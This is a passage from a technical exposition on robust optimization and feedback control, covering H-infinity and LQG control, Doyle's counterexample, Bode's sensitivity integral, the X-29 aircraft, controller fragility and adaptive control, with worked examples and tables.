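*Globalized robust counterparts*, which Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced, control how fast the plan deteriorates. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) explains that the constraint must hold throughout an inner set, while in a larger outer set the planner allows violations in proportion to the distance from the inner one. For the truck, with inner set U and a permitted rate k, this means

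$$\sum_j(\bar a_j+d_jz_j)x_j-b\;\le\;k\,\mathrm{dist}(z,U)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the outer set}$$

If the outer set contains all possible errors and the distance adds up the differences in each z_j, this is equivalent to the usual robust constraint plus the condition d_j x_j ≤ k for every good. The haulier gets the extra protection by limiting how much any one good can add to the overload. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) applies the same principle to games, and *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) extends it to ambiguity sets.

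A proportional limit can still permit a disastrous overload. If all 200 goods are 1 kg too heavy, the errors lie at a distance of 166 from the budget set with Γ = 33.9. With k = 1, the constraint permits an overload of 166 kg, and the actual overload is 166 kg.

Robust satisficing limits deterioration in the same way, but with distance measured from the forecast instead of an inner set. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under convexity and some technical conditions, at least one of its solutions is also the robust optimum for some radius. In the hub example, accepting a 4% higher cost under the forecast gives the same location as a radius of 0.1. This weakens the argument that robust optimization moves fragility elsewhere, since a decision can be optimal for one set and still have a limit on its cost at every distance beyond that set.

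One method compares a decision's worst-case cost at each radius with the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve at that radius, then chooses the decision that minimizes the largest gap. When the worst-case cost rises linearly with the radius and the planner weights all gaps equally, only the smallest and largest radii matter. If the minimized gap is still large, no single decision does well at all radii.

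Stress tests apply errors that the plan was not designed for. The table shows such a test for the truck with 200 goods, and the effect of adding a flat margin of 20 kg to the buffer. Each good is 1 kg too heavy or too light with equal probability unless stated otherwise. The probabilities use the normal approximation.

| Actual errors | Overload with a 33.9 kg buffer | With 20 kg more |
|---|---|---|
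| As assumed | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 kg instead of 1 kg | 5% | 0.7% |
| Too heavy in 55% of cases | 18% | 1% |
| Too heavy in 60% of cases | 69% | 17% |
| All 200 wrong in the same direction | 50% | 50% |

A small bias does more harm than a 50% increase in the size of the errors, so the haulier should first check whether the scale reads correctly on average. Such tests cover only the errors somebody thinks of. If the planner optimizes the plan to pass them, the tested errors become part of the uncertainty set and the tests no longer provide independent evidence.

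Some protection does not depend on a model. Embrechts and colleagues mention an investor who sells the whole asset, which gives the same result whatever the true distribution but gives up any future gains. Most planners cannot withdraw completely, but they can add a flat margin. For a single constraint, adding 20 kg has the same effect as raising Γ from 33.9 to 53.9. In a plan with many constraints, raising Γ adds protection only where the model includes errors, while a flat margin on every constraint also protects those the planner believed to be exact.

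## H-infinity control against the worst disturbance

The haulier loads the truck once and cannot correct the load later, whereas a feedback controller such as an autopilot makes corrections many times a second. Feedback itself protects against wrong models, because it corrects deviations that nobody forecast. But a correction that is too strong or too late adds to the deviation it should remove. The next correction is then larger still, and the system becomes unstable.

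Engineers use two margins to measure how far a loop is from this point. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. An actuator that pushes harder than commanded, for example, increases that strength. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where a signal comes back around the loop at its original size.

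### LQG control and Doyle's counterexample

*Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control* is nominal optimization applied to feedback. The designer assumes a linear model with normally distributed noise:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + w, \qquad y = Cx + v$$

Here x is the state of the system, u is the control signal, y is the measurements, and w and v are noise of known strength. The aim is to minimize the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes deviations and control effort. In the optimal controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from the measurements, and a fixed gain matrix turns the estimate into a control signal.

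Early applications of LQG control were disappointing. In *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, Safonov and Fan (1997) recount a classified 1970s study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Theorists had one reassuring result, which was that if the controller measures every state exactly, the optimal loop stays stable when the gain of each control channel falls by half or rises without limit, even if all the channels change at once.

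Doyle's 1978 counterexample showed that this guarantee disappears once a Kalman filter supplies the state. His system has two states, and the controller measures only the first:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

The cost is q(x₁+x₂)² + u², and the noise w has intensity σ. Suppose q = σ = 1 and the actuator delivers m times the commanded signal. The LQG loop is stable only for m between 0.921 and 1.056, so it becomes unstable if the gain rises by about 6% or falls by about 8%. With exact measurements of both states, the loop would be stable for any m above 0.47.

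Other weights don't help. The upper limit on m is 1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4+σ) and f = 2 + √(4+q). Both d and f are greater than 4, so the loop never tolerates a rise of more than 6.25%, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each control signal with m = 1, so its estimate of the state is wrong whenever m is different.

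Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. If the designer assumes extremely strong noise (intensity 10⁶) that enters only where the control signal does, the filter relies more on measurements, and the loop tolerates any m between 0.52 and 6.05. The filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, so here too robustness worsens nominal performance.

### The average response and the worst one

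Let G(iω) be the response of the closed loop to a sinusoidal disturbance of frequency ω, with the deviations and control effort as outputs. The two norms summarize it differently:

$$\|G\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |G(i\omega)|^2\,d\omega, \qquad \|G\|_\infty = \max_\omega |G(i\omega)|$$

The squared *H2 norm* is the average cost when the disturbance is white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. LQG control minimizes this cost. The *H-infinity norm* is the height of the highest peak of |G(iω)|, and its square is the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. With several disturbances, |G(iω)| in the second formula is the largest amplification of any combination of them.

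Checking the gain at a finite set of frequencies can miss a narrow peak. One example in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, a set of lecture slides by Bernharsson and Åström from Lund University, has a norm of 50.25, but checking 400 frequencies finds a maximum of only 43.53. Software avoids this error by using an exact algebraic condition to test whether the norm lies below a trial value, then narrowing the interval that contains the norm.

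A system with one state shows how the two norms conflict:

$$\dot x = x + u + w, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \text{cost } x^2 + u^2$$

Without control, x grows exponentially. With it, ẋ = −(k−1)x + w, which is stable for k > 1. White noise of unit intensity then gives x a variance of 1/(2(k−1)), and each unit of x² costs 1 + k², so

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{1+k^2}{2(k-1)}, \qquad \text{worst-case gain} = \frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{k-1}$$

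The worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction, because the response is largest at zero frequency.

| Feedback gain k | Average cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.414 (lowest average) | 2.414 | 1.848 |
| 3.097 | 2.525 | 1.552 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 1.275 |
| 10 | 5.61 | 1.117 |

Raising k from 2.414 to 3.097 cuts the worst-case gain by 16% and adds 4.6% to the average cost. Raising k from 3.097 to 5 cuts the gain by nearly the same amount, 0.28, but adds seven times as much to the average cost per unit of reduction. Between 5 and 10, the added cost per unit is about 40 times that of the first step. The gain stays above 1 for every k, while the average cost grows without limit as k increases.

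The average cost is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from k = 2.414 hardly changes it, while the worst-case gain starts to fall immediately. At the corner optimum of a linear program, such as the haulier's, cost rises from the first step away. The first bit of protection therefore often adds less to a controller's cost than to the haulier's.

### The game against nature

The value 3.097 comes from treating the disturbance as an opponent. The controller picks u, nature picks w, and nature pays γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. The score is

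$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\right) dt$$

If the controller can keep the score at or below zero for every disturbance, starting from x = 0, then the worst-case gain is at most γ. To find such a controller, add the derivative of Xx² to the integrand, where X is a number still to be chosen. This changes nothing, since x starts and ends at zero. If X satisfies

$$1 + 2X - X^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right) = 0$$

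the score equals

$$\int_0^\infty (u + Xx)^2\,dt \;-\; \gamma^2\int_0^\infty \left(w - \frac{Xx}{\gamma^2}\right)^2 dt$$

Setting u = −Xx makes the first term zero, and the rest cannot be positive. For γ = 2, the positive solution is X = 3.097, which gives the second row of the table. The actual worst-case gain is 1.552, lower than 2 because γ is only an upper bound. As γ goes to infinity, the penalty on disturbances grows without limit and X approaches the LQG value of 2.414.

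The condition on X is a *Riccati equation*. For a system with many states, X is a matrix and the equation reads

$$A^\top X + XA + Q - X\left(B_uB_u^\top - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}B_wB_w^\top\right)X = 0$$

where B_u and B_w show how the control and the disturbance enter. The designer lowers γ until no valid solution remains, which in the example happens at γ = 1. If the controller has only noisy measurements, it needs a second Riccati equation for the estimator and a condition that links the two solutions. In Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, the first general solution, from 1984, needed several equations of growing size and produced very complicated controllers. The formulas above date from the late 1980s and look much like those of LQG.

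The worst disturbance is w = Xx/γ², or 0.77x when γ = 2, so, unlike a gust, it always pushes the system further in the direction it has already moved. Doyle concedes that planning for an adversarial disturbance would seem misguided if the same mathematics did not also cover errors in the model.

### From the worst disturbance to the wrong model

A model error can do what a gust cannot. If an actuator is 20% too weak, the missing push is proportional to the command, so it depends on the state at every moment. To analyse such errors, the designer writes the true system as a known loop G connected to an unknown stable component Δ, with the scale chosen so that ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1. The *small-gain theorem* states that the combined loop is stable for every such Δ exactly when

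$$\|G\|_\infty < 1$$

If the norm is below 1, a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop and dies out. If the norm is 1 or more, some permitted Δ returns a signal at full size and with the right timing to sustain itself. Doyle regards the second result as the contribution of robust control, since the first had been known since the 1960s.

In the one-state system, suppose the actuator's error, as a fraction of the command, can have any size up to some limit and any timing. The gain from the error back to the command is k/(k−1), so the loop tolerates errors of up to (k−1)/k. This is 59% for k = 2.414, 68% for k = 3.097 and 80% for k = 5. The theorem's bound is tight here, because at k = 2.414 an actuator that loses 59% of its strength reduces the effective k to 1, where stability ends.

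Models are usually accurate for slow motions and poor for fast ones, so designers multiply G by *weighting functions* of frequency. If the relative model error can reach |W(iω)|, the condition becomes |W(iω)T(iω)| < 1 at every frequency, where T is the closed-loop response from command to output. Designers use other weights to specify how much deviation and control effort are acceptable.

The result depends heavily on these choices, and the theme of Bernharsson and Åström's slides is "You get what you ask for!" In one of their examples, a lightly damped system, the first design kept the peak response to disturbances at 0.1 with a peak controller gain of 42. But the controller still reacted strongly at very high frequencies, where it mostly amplified sensor noise. Adding a weight against fast control signals reduced the H2 norm from sensor noise to the control signal from 4,200 to 126. The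 disturbance response stayed the same, but the peak gain rose to 67.

### Several errors at once

The small-gain theorem lets Δ mix all its inputs and outputs freely. Real errors often have more structure. One valve may deliver too much while another delivers too little, but an error in the first does not feed into the second. The *structured singular value*, μ, takes this into account:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\| : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0,\ \Delta \text{ has the stated structure}\}}$$

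M is the response of the known loop at one frequency, and the minimum is the smallest permitted error that makes the loop unstable. Suppose that a signal grows tenfold on its way from the first error to the second and shrinks tenfold on its way back:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest amplification is 10, so the ordinary test guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. But the two errors are separate, and a signal that passes through both returns at δ₁δ₂ times its original size, so the system remains stable as long as both errors are below 1. Here μ = 1, and a design that ignored this structure would be ten times too cautious.

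Testing one error at a time is the opposite mistake, because it misses the effect of errors that occur together. Bernhardsson and Åström give the example of a distillation column with two valves, whose controller works smoothly in the nominal model. If one valve delivers 20% too much and the other 20% too little, the response overshoots by 500%.

Computing μ exactly is hard when there are many errors, so engineers compute an upper bound on it instead, rescaling the signals between the components to make the bound as low as possible. In the example, changing units so that 10 and 0.1 both become 1 gives the exact answer. Safonov and Fan report that finding the best rescaling is a convex problem and that the bound is exact for up to three complex-valued errors. *μ-synthesis* designs a controller for fixed scales, finds better scales for that controller, and repeats. It often works well but may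 not find the best controller.

### Risk aversion and relative entropy

*Risk-sensitive control*, which the mathematician Peter Whittle developed, keeps the noise model of LQG and changes the objective. If C is the total cost of a run, the controller minimizes

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{C/\lambda}\big]$$

so expensive runs count more than in an average, and more so for small λ. The same expression appeared in the dual for a Kullback-Leibler ball. The reason is an identity:

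$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{C/\lambda}\big] = \max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \lambda\,D(Q,P)\big\}$$

D(Q, P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which control engineers and economists usually call relative entropy. A designer who trusts the noise distribution P but dislikes runs with high loss therefore chooses the same controller as one who doubts P but cares only about the average loss.

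For continuous-time systems, risk-sensitive control also solves the H-infinity game. Nature can change white noise at a finite relative entropy only by adding a disturbance w to it, and the relative entropy is then half the average energy of w. A penalty of λ per unit of relative entropy is therefore the same as a penalty of γ² = λ/2 per unit of energy. In the one-state system, risk-sensitive control with λ = 8 gives k = 3.097, the same as H-infinity control with γ = 2.

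Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of economic policy on this equivalence, in which the decision maker treats a model as an approximation and guards against others that are statistically close to it. Their theory also suggests choosing γ according to how long the worst case would take to detect. For γ = 2, the worst-case disturbance adds about 0.11 to the relative entropy per unit of time. If the disturbance were real, a record of about 26 time units would typically favour the worst-case model over the nominal one by 20 to 1. An engineer with a much longer record and no sign of such a disturbance could reasonably use a higher γ.

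A single limit on relative entropy for a whole run allows all of the deviation from the nominal model to occur in one time step. *Distributionally Robust LQG control under Distributed Uncertainty* (2023) sets a separate limit for each time step, which leads to a risk-sensitive controller whose λ varies over time. In *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025), Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues extend this to noisy measurements and prove that the best controller is still linear.

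### Wasserstein sets in control

Distributionally robust control with Wasserstein sets starts from recorded disturbances and limits how far an adversary can move them, usually measured by squared distance. *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021) replaces this hard limit with a penalty of λ per unit of squared distance. This again leads to a Riccati equation, with 1/λ in place of 1/γ². If the recorded disturbances average zero, the controller is the H-infinity controller for γ² = λ and approaches the LQG controller as λ grows.

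*The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) uses a ball of fixed radius and lets disturbances be correlated over time. A radius of zero gives the H2 controller, and as the radius grows without limit, the controller approaches the H-infinity one. For radii in between, no controller with a finite number of internal variables is exactly optimal, so the paper computes approximations. A parallel paper, *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (2024), minimizes regret instead of cost.

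Martin and Belgioioso (2026) show in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* that, for a linear controller and zero-mean noise, the expected cost depends on the noise distribution only through its covariance. Noise with rare, huge shocks therefore has the same expected cost as normally distributed noise with the same covariance. Controllers designed with these sets guard against noise that is stronger or more correlated than in the data, but they account for a long tail only to the extent that it raises the covariance.

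A set of noise distributions does not necessarily cover errors in the system model. In Kim and Yang's game, the adversary can react to the state, so the controller inherits the stability guarantee of H-infinity control. If the noise must be independent from one moment to the next, it cannot reproduce the effect of a weak actuator, and the guarantee does not follow.

Schöbi, Lanzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions*, require the noise to be independent and have the same distribution at every step. They tested their controller on a simulated inverted pendulum in more than 6,000 scenarios with varying true noise, assumed noise and radius, each over 500 runs of 15 seconds. The nominal controller was sometimes better when the assumed noise was accurate, but the robust controller avoided the very high costs that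 the nominal one had in the worst scenarios.

A two-step example in the same paper illustrates that the benefit of robustness depends on what nature is allowed to do. The controller chooses how strongly to react to one noisy measurement. The ambiguity set allows the standard deviation to rise from 1 to as much as 6 for the disturbances and 2 for the measurement noise. Schöbi and colleagues give the worst-case costs 372, 391 and 425, and the other values in the table follow from their cost formula.

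| Controller | Cost with the assumed noise | Worst case, same noise at both steps | Worst case, noise may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 15.5 | 373 | 484 |
| Robust, same noise at both steps | 15.7 | 372 | about 520 |
| Robust, noise may change | 18.4 | 391 | 425 |

If the noise stays the same, the robust design lowers the worst-case cost by less than 1%, because most of the cost comes from a disturbance that arrives too late to correct. If the noise can change, the third controller lowers the worst-case cost by 12% but raises the cost under the assumed noise by 19%. The second controller, which was made robust against the wrong set, does worse than the nominal one when the noise changes.

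Martin and Belgioioso bound the price of a Wasserstein ball in general. If the ball of radius ρ contains the true distribution, the relative extra cost compared with a controller that knows this distribution is at most

$$\frac{2\rho\,(2\beta + \rho)}{s^2}$$

where β is the largest standard deviation in the data in any direction and s is the smallest true one. With both equal to 1, a radius of 0.01 costs at most 4% and a radius of 0.1 at most 42%. The bound grows linearly for small radii and quadratically for large ones.

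The difficulty is again the number of observations required. The paper's test uses an unstable system over five steps, where the noise has 14 components, so halving a small tolerance would take about 16,000 times as many observations. The bound held in the simulations even though they used far fewer observations than the theory requires. With 50 or 100 observations, a small radius lowered the true cost, as in the stocking problem with five demand records. With thousands of observations, any robustness raised the true cost.

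*On the Global Optimality of Linear Policies* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in another system, with a slightly higher average cost under the assumed noise and a lower one under adversarial noise. All these tests are simulations, and Schöbi and colleagues leave a trial on a physical pendulum to future work.

### Practice and simpler controllers

H-infinity control has a longer practical record. British researchers flew an H-infinity controller on an experimental Harrier jump jet in the 1990s, and standard engineering software now computes H-infinity and μ-synthesis controllers. Still, most industrial control loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

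One reason is that robust design requires someone to decide how wrong the model may be at each frequency, and Bernhardsson and Åström warn that building these uncertainty models is not trivial. The controller also tends to have as many internal variables as the model and its weights combined, whereas a PID controller has only three settings, which a technician can retune on site.

A well-tuned PID controller can also be robust. On Doyle's 1978 system, a PID controller tuned by a standard rule keeps the loop stable if the gain falls by almost two thirds or rises by any amount. Its phase margin is 46°, compared with 9° for the LQG controller. But it reacts about nine times as fast, so an unmodelled delay of 0.08 time units makes the loop unstable, while the LQG loop tolerates a delay of 0.13.

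## Limits on what any feedback controller can protect

Better design can improve some trade-offs between a controller's robustness and its performance, but others hold for every controller because they depend on the system being controlled and the speed of the hardware.

### Sensitivity and Bode's integral

Let L(iω) be the combined response of the controller and the system to a signal of frequency ω on one trip around the loop. The *sensitivity function* is

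$$S(i\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + L(i\omega)}$$

A disturbance at frequency ω that would shift the output by 1 without feedback shifts it by |S(iω)| with feedback. Feedback therefore shrinks disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1. The peak of |S|, written M, also measures how close the loop is to instability. A signal sustains itself when L = −1, and the shortest distance between L and −1 is 1/M. The loop therefore stays stable if its gain rises by any factor below M/(M−1), and its phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)).

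*Bode's integral*, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, fixes the total of ln|S| over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

Each p_k is an *unstable pole*, meaning that without feedback some deviation grows in proportion to exp(p_k t). The formula holds if the loop is linear, does not change over time, and is stable with feedback, and if L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies.

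If neither the system nor the controller is unstable on its own, the total is zero. For instance, halving disturbances over a band 1 rad/s wide then requires amplifying them by 10% over a band 7.3 rad/s wide. If either has unstable poles, the total is positive, so the amplification must outweigh the reduction. In *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

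In the one-state system ẋ = x + u + w with u = −kx, |S| is below 1 at every frequency when k is above 2. This apparent exception to the law arises because L falls off only as 1/ω, which would require an actuator that follows arbitrarily fast commands. With an actuator that lags by 0.1 time units, the integral equals π for every stabilizing k. At k = 3.097, |S| is then 0.48 for a steady disturbance and peaks at 1.27. Raising k to 10 lowers the steady-disturbance value to 0.11 but raises the peak to 1.58.

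According to Stein, a controller could spread the amplification thinly enough to do no harm only if L followed a precise curve over a huge range of frequencies, and real hardware does not behave predictably at very high frequencies. He calls the range where hardware is predictable the *available bandwidth*, Ω_a. Above Ω_a, designers can only make sure that L is small, so |S| is close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the integral. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to fit below Ω_a.

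### The X-29

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose pitched up, the lift increased and pitched it up further. In some flight conditions the unstable pole was about 6 rad/s, so a deviation doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s.

The average of ln|S| between 0 and Ω_a must then be πp/Ω_a, and the peak cannot be lower than the average:

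$$M \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p}{\Omega_a}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{6\pi}{40}\right) \approx 1.60$$

A controller reaches 1.60 only if it amplifies disturbances by that factor at every frequency up to 40 rad/s, so it would be useless for rejecting them. Stein's target curve instead starts at zero, rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s and stays flat from there to Ω_a. Integrating ln|S| along this curve gives

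$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right) \approx 1.73$$

which Stein gives as about 1.75. A peak of 1.60 guarantees a phase margin of 36°, and one of 1.73 guarantees 34°. Stein's smoothed version of the curve, which a real controller could produce, reached 35°. The military standard required 45°, and only a peak of 1.31 or less guarantees that. Several design teams failed to meet the standard, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

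However, these phase margins are guaranteed minimums, and a loop can exceed them. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) includes a detailed model of the X-29 at Mach 0.7 with a sensitivity peak of 1.8, which guarantees a phase margin of only 32°, but the model's actual margin is 45°. The integral therefore limits the peak but doesn't prove that a 45° margin was impossible at 6 rad/s. The evidence that it was impossible is that no team found a suitable controller.

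Grauer also tested the integral on three versions of one X-29 loop with different filters. Their peaks differed, but the integral was 9.587 each time, or π times the unstable pole of 3.05 rad/s. Stein had attributed the available bandwidth of 40 rad/s to fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate. Grauer found that the main limit was an actuator that began to lag at about 20 rad/s, and that a filter in the controller had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s. At 25 rad/s, the minimum peak for a pole of 6 rad/s would be 2.13 instead of 1.60. The minimum of 1.60 therefore depends partly on the controller, even though the integral holds for every controller.

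For the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable, the formula predicted lower peaks than detailed models showed. The gain and phase margins were nevertheless acceptable when checked directly. Grauer considers the method useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for design.

### Delays, sensors and actuators

Delay adds a limit of its own, which Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, derives in a few lines. Let T = 1 − S, the response from command to output. At an unstable pole p, L is infinite, so T(p) = 1. If the loop contains a delay τ, T is the product of exp(−τs) and a stable function N(s), so N(p) = exp(pτ). A stable function is never larger in the right half of the complex plane than its peak over real frequencies, where the delay factor has size 1. Hence

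$$\max_\omega |T(i\omega)| \;\ge\; e^{p\tau}$$

If relative model errors can occur at any frequency, then by the small-gain theorem a controller can guarantee stability only for errors smaller than the inverse of this peak.

Balancing a stick on one hand shows the effect. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the tip has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), and Doyle uses a human reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. For a 1-metre stick, the peak of |T| is at least 2.6, so the controller can tolerate errors of at most 39%. For a 27-centimetre stick, which is as unstable as the X-29, the peak is at least 6 and the limit falls to 17%.

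The error limit also depends on which part of the stick the person watches. The hand and the tip can swing apart at a growing rate while the midpoint stays still, so someone who watches only the midpoint sees nothing wrong. Engineers call the growth rate z of such a hidden motion an *unstable zero*. It multiplies Doyle's bound by (z+p)/|z−p|. For the midpoint, z = 1.41p and the factor is 5.8, so the error limit for the 1-metre stick falls from 39% to 7%. Watching the tip removes the unstable zero. *Understanding robust control theory via stick balancing* (2016), which covers poles, zeros, delay and noise, notes that anyone can check such effects with an extendable pointer.

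A better-placed sensor can thus remove an unstable zero, and a faster one can shorten the delay. But better sensors help little if something else limits the bandwidth. The X-29's sensors were good to at least 120 rad/s, three times the available bandwidth. Faster actuators or a stiffer airframe can raise the available bandwidth Ω_a, but only a redesign of the system can lower the unstable pole p. Since the minimum peak depends on the ratio p/Ω_a, halving p helps as much as doubling Ω_a. Either change would have lowered the X-29's minimum peak from 1.60 to 1.27. Stein's rule of thumb is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

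The redesign has its own drawbacks, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which adds weight and counteracts some of the lift. The X-29's designers accepted a slight instability at supersonic speeds for efficiency, but the lift moves forward at lower speeds, which made the aircraft far more unstable.

Actuators also have limits on how far and how fast they can move, and S does not include these limits. Suppose u in the one-state system cannot go below −1. Once x exceeds 1, ẋ = x + u is positive whatever the controller does, and x grows without limit. A controller with bounded actuators can therefore stabilize an unstable system only for small enough deviations. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller with limited actuator speed, small commands gave an orderly response, and slightly larger ones made the aircraft diverge.

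Oscillations involving saturated actuators caused a prototype Saab Gripen fighter to crash in 1989, and a redesigned version crashed for similar reasons in 1993. Stein also applies the idea to the Chernobyl accident. The reactor was unstable at low power, with a pole of only 1.5 to 2 rad/s, but the control rods entered too slowly to stop the rise in power. Stein presents this as his own simplified reading. The operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could have saved the plant.

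### Controllers that fail when their own coefficients change

Errors in the controller itself can also make a loop unstable. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples in which tiny changes to the coefficients of H2, H-infinity and μ-synthesis controllers destabilized the loop. They added that such fragility usually shows up as extremely poor gain and phase margins.

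Their first example has an unstable pole at 2 and an unstable zero at 1. The designer maximized the factor by which the gain could rise without destabilizing the loop, and reached 3.5. But the loop became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08% or the phase shifted by 0.17°.

Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998) published both sides of the dispute that followed in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. Makila argued that the problem was well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that a different optimization criterion or implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

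Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, reworked the examples. Makila had found a calculation error in the first controller, but even the corrected version failed if the gain fell by 0.35%, and could fail if all its coefficients shifted by 0.14%. They blame the design criterion, which optimized for increases in gain but not decreases. When they minimized the peak of |S| instead, the controller tolerated a 25% fall or a 50% rise in gain, and a 14% change in its coefficients.

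The phase margin of this better controller was still only 19° because of the system's pole and zero. The factor (z+p)/|z−p| is 3, which is a lower bound on the peaks of both |S| and |T|, so no controller for this system can bring M below 3. A peak of 3 guarantees a phase margin of only 19°. The poor choice of criterion thus made a difficult system much worse, similar to the way minimizing value at risk hid large losses where the measure did not count them.

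Part of the reported fragility came from how Keel and Bhattacharyya measured it. They divided the smallest destabilizing change by the combined size of all the coefficients. In a controller for a magnetic suspension, the largest coefficients were near 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸, and the destabilizing change was about 1,180. By that ratio, the loop seemed to tolerate changes of only about 10⁻¹³%. But the change fell almost entirely on one coefficient of about 1,470, which it altered by 80%. Moreira and Basilio calculated that all the coefficients could vary by up to 6.6% at once without destabilizing the loop. For the other two optimal designs they retested, the figures were 1% and 4.3%.

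A digital processor stores coefficients far more accurately than that, so rounding alone would rarely destabilize these loops. A loop that fails when its gain falls by 0.35% is a bigger problem, because few actuators hold their gain that precisely. The examples are too few and too simple to show that robust methods usually produce fragile controllers, but they are a good reason to check margins that the design criterion left out.

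### Is fragility conserved in general?

Csete and Doyle (2002) argue in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* that advanced technology and living organisms have come to resemble each other because both need robustness in uncertain environments. Both use many layers of feedback, whose complexity stays mostly hidden until it contributes to a rare cascading failure. According to Scientific Computing World, they also argue that robustness may be a conserved quantity. If so, a system that becomes more robust to some disturbances must become more fragile to others, which would explain why complex systems are "robust yet fragile".

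A version of this is a theorem for linear feedback loops. Suppose a loop halves the amplitude of disturbances below 1 rad/s and amplifies those between 1 and 8.3 rad/s by 10%. If 90% of the disturbance energy lies in the lower band, as the designer expected, and the rest lies in the upper band, feedback reduces the total energy of the deviations by 65%. If all the disturbances move to the upper band, the total is 21% higher than it would be without feedback.

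But the example also shows that total harm is not conserved. Bode's integral weights all frequencies equally, but disturbances are stronger at some than at others, so a good controller can greatly reduce the total harm. The integral also does not imply that a system is robust to common disturbances and fragile to rare ones. A rare disturbance at a well-protected frequency does little harm, provided that it does not saturate the actuators.

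Doyle applies the same kind of bound to glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar for energy. Glycolysis uses some of its own product to get started, which gives the model an unstable pole and an unstable zero. The bound is a theorem about the model, and experiments have to establish whether the model describes real cells. In Doyle's analysis, cells can reduce the fragility by putting more resources into enzymes, so robustness uses resources as well as creating fragility elsewhere.

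Doyle's list of possible applications of these "universal laws" also includes wildfires, cities, literature and fashion. Reviewers he quotes object that biological systems are too diverse for universal laws, and he answers that anyone who agrees should stay off commercial aircraft. His answer works for aircraft because engineers can write down L and measure S. The conservation law is only an analogy when applied to literature, because nobody has defined a comparable quantity for it.

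Outside feedback loops, robustness often means sacrificing some performance, but without a conservation law that fixes the total, as with the flat margin on the haulier's truck. Rare cascading failures are consistent with such a law, but they could also have a simpler explanation: somebody optimized the system for the expected case and left little margin for anything else.

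## Fixed robust controllers and controllers that adapt

An H-infinity controller keeps the same settings for its whole working life and relies on its margins to cover errors in the model. An *adaptive controller* uses its measurements to correct the model and changes its settings as it runs. A system with one unknown number, a, shows when fixed settings are good enough:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

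Here x is the deviation to keep small, u is the control signal, and w is independent noise with variance 1. A designer who knows a would choose u = −ax, which cancels everything except the latest noise and leaves x with a variance of 1. With the rule u = −kx, the variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-(a-k)^2}$$

provided that k and a differ by less than 1. Otherwise the variance grows without limit.

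If a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the fixed rule u = −x keeps the variance to at most 4/3 of the optimum, and many operators would see no reason to learn a. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the interval widens. The worst variance is 2.8 for a between 0.2 and 1.8, and 10 for a between 0.05 and 1.95. If the interval is 2 or more wide, every k differs by at least 1 from some possible a, so no fixed gain stabilizes every case. The controller then has to learn from past measurements which gain to use.

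### Estimate, redesign, act

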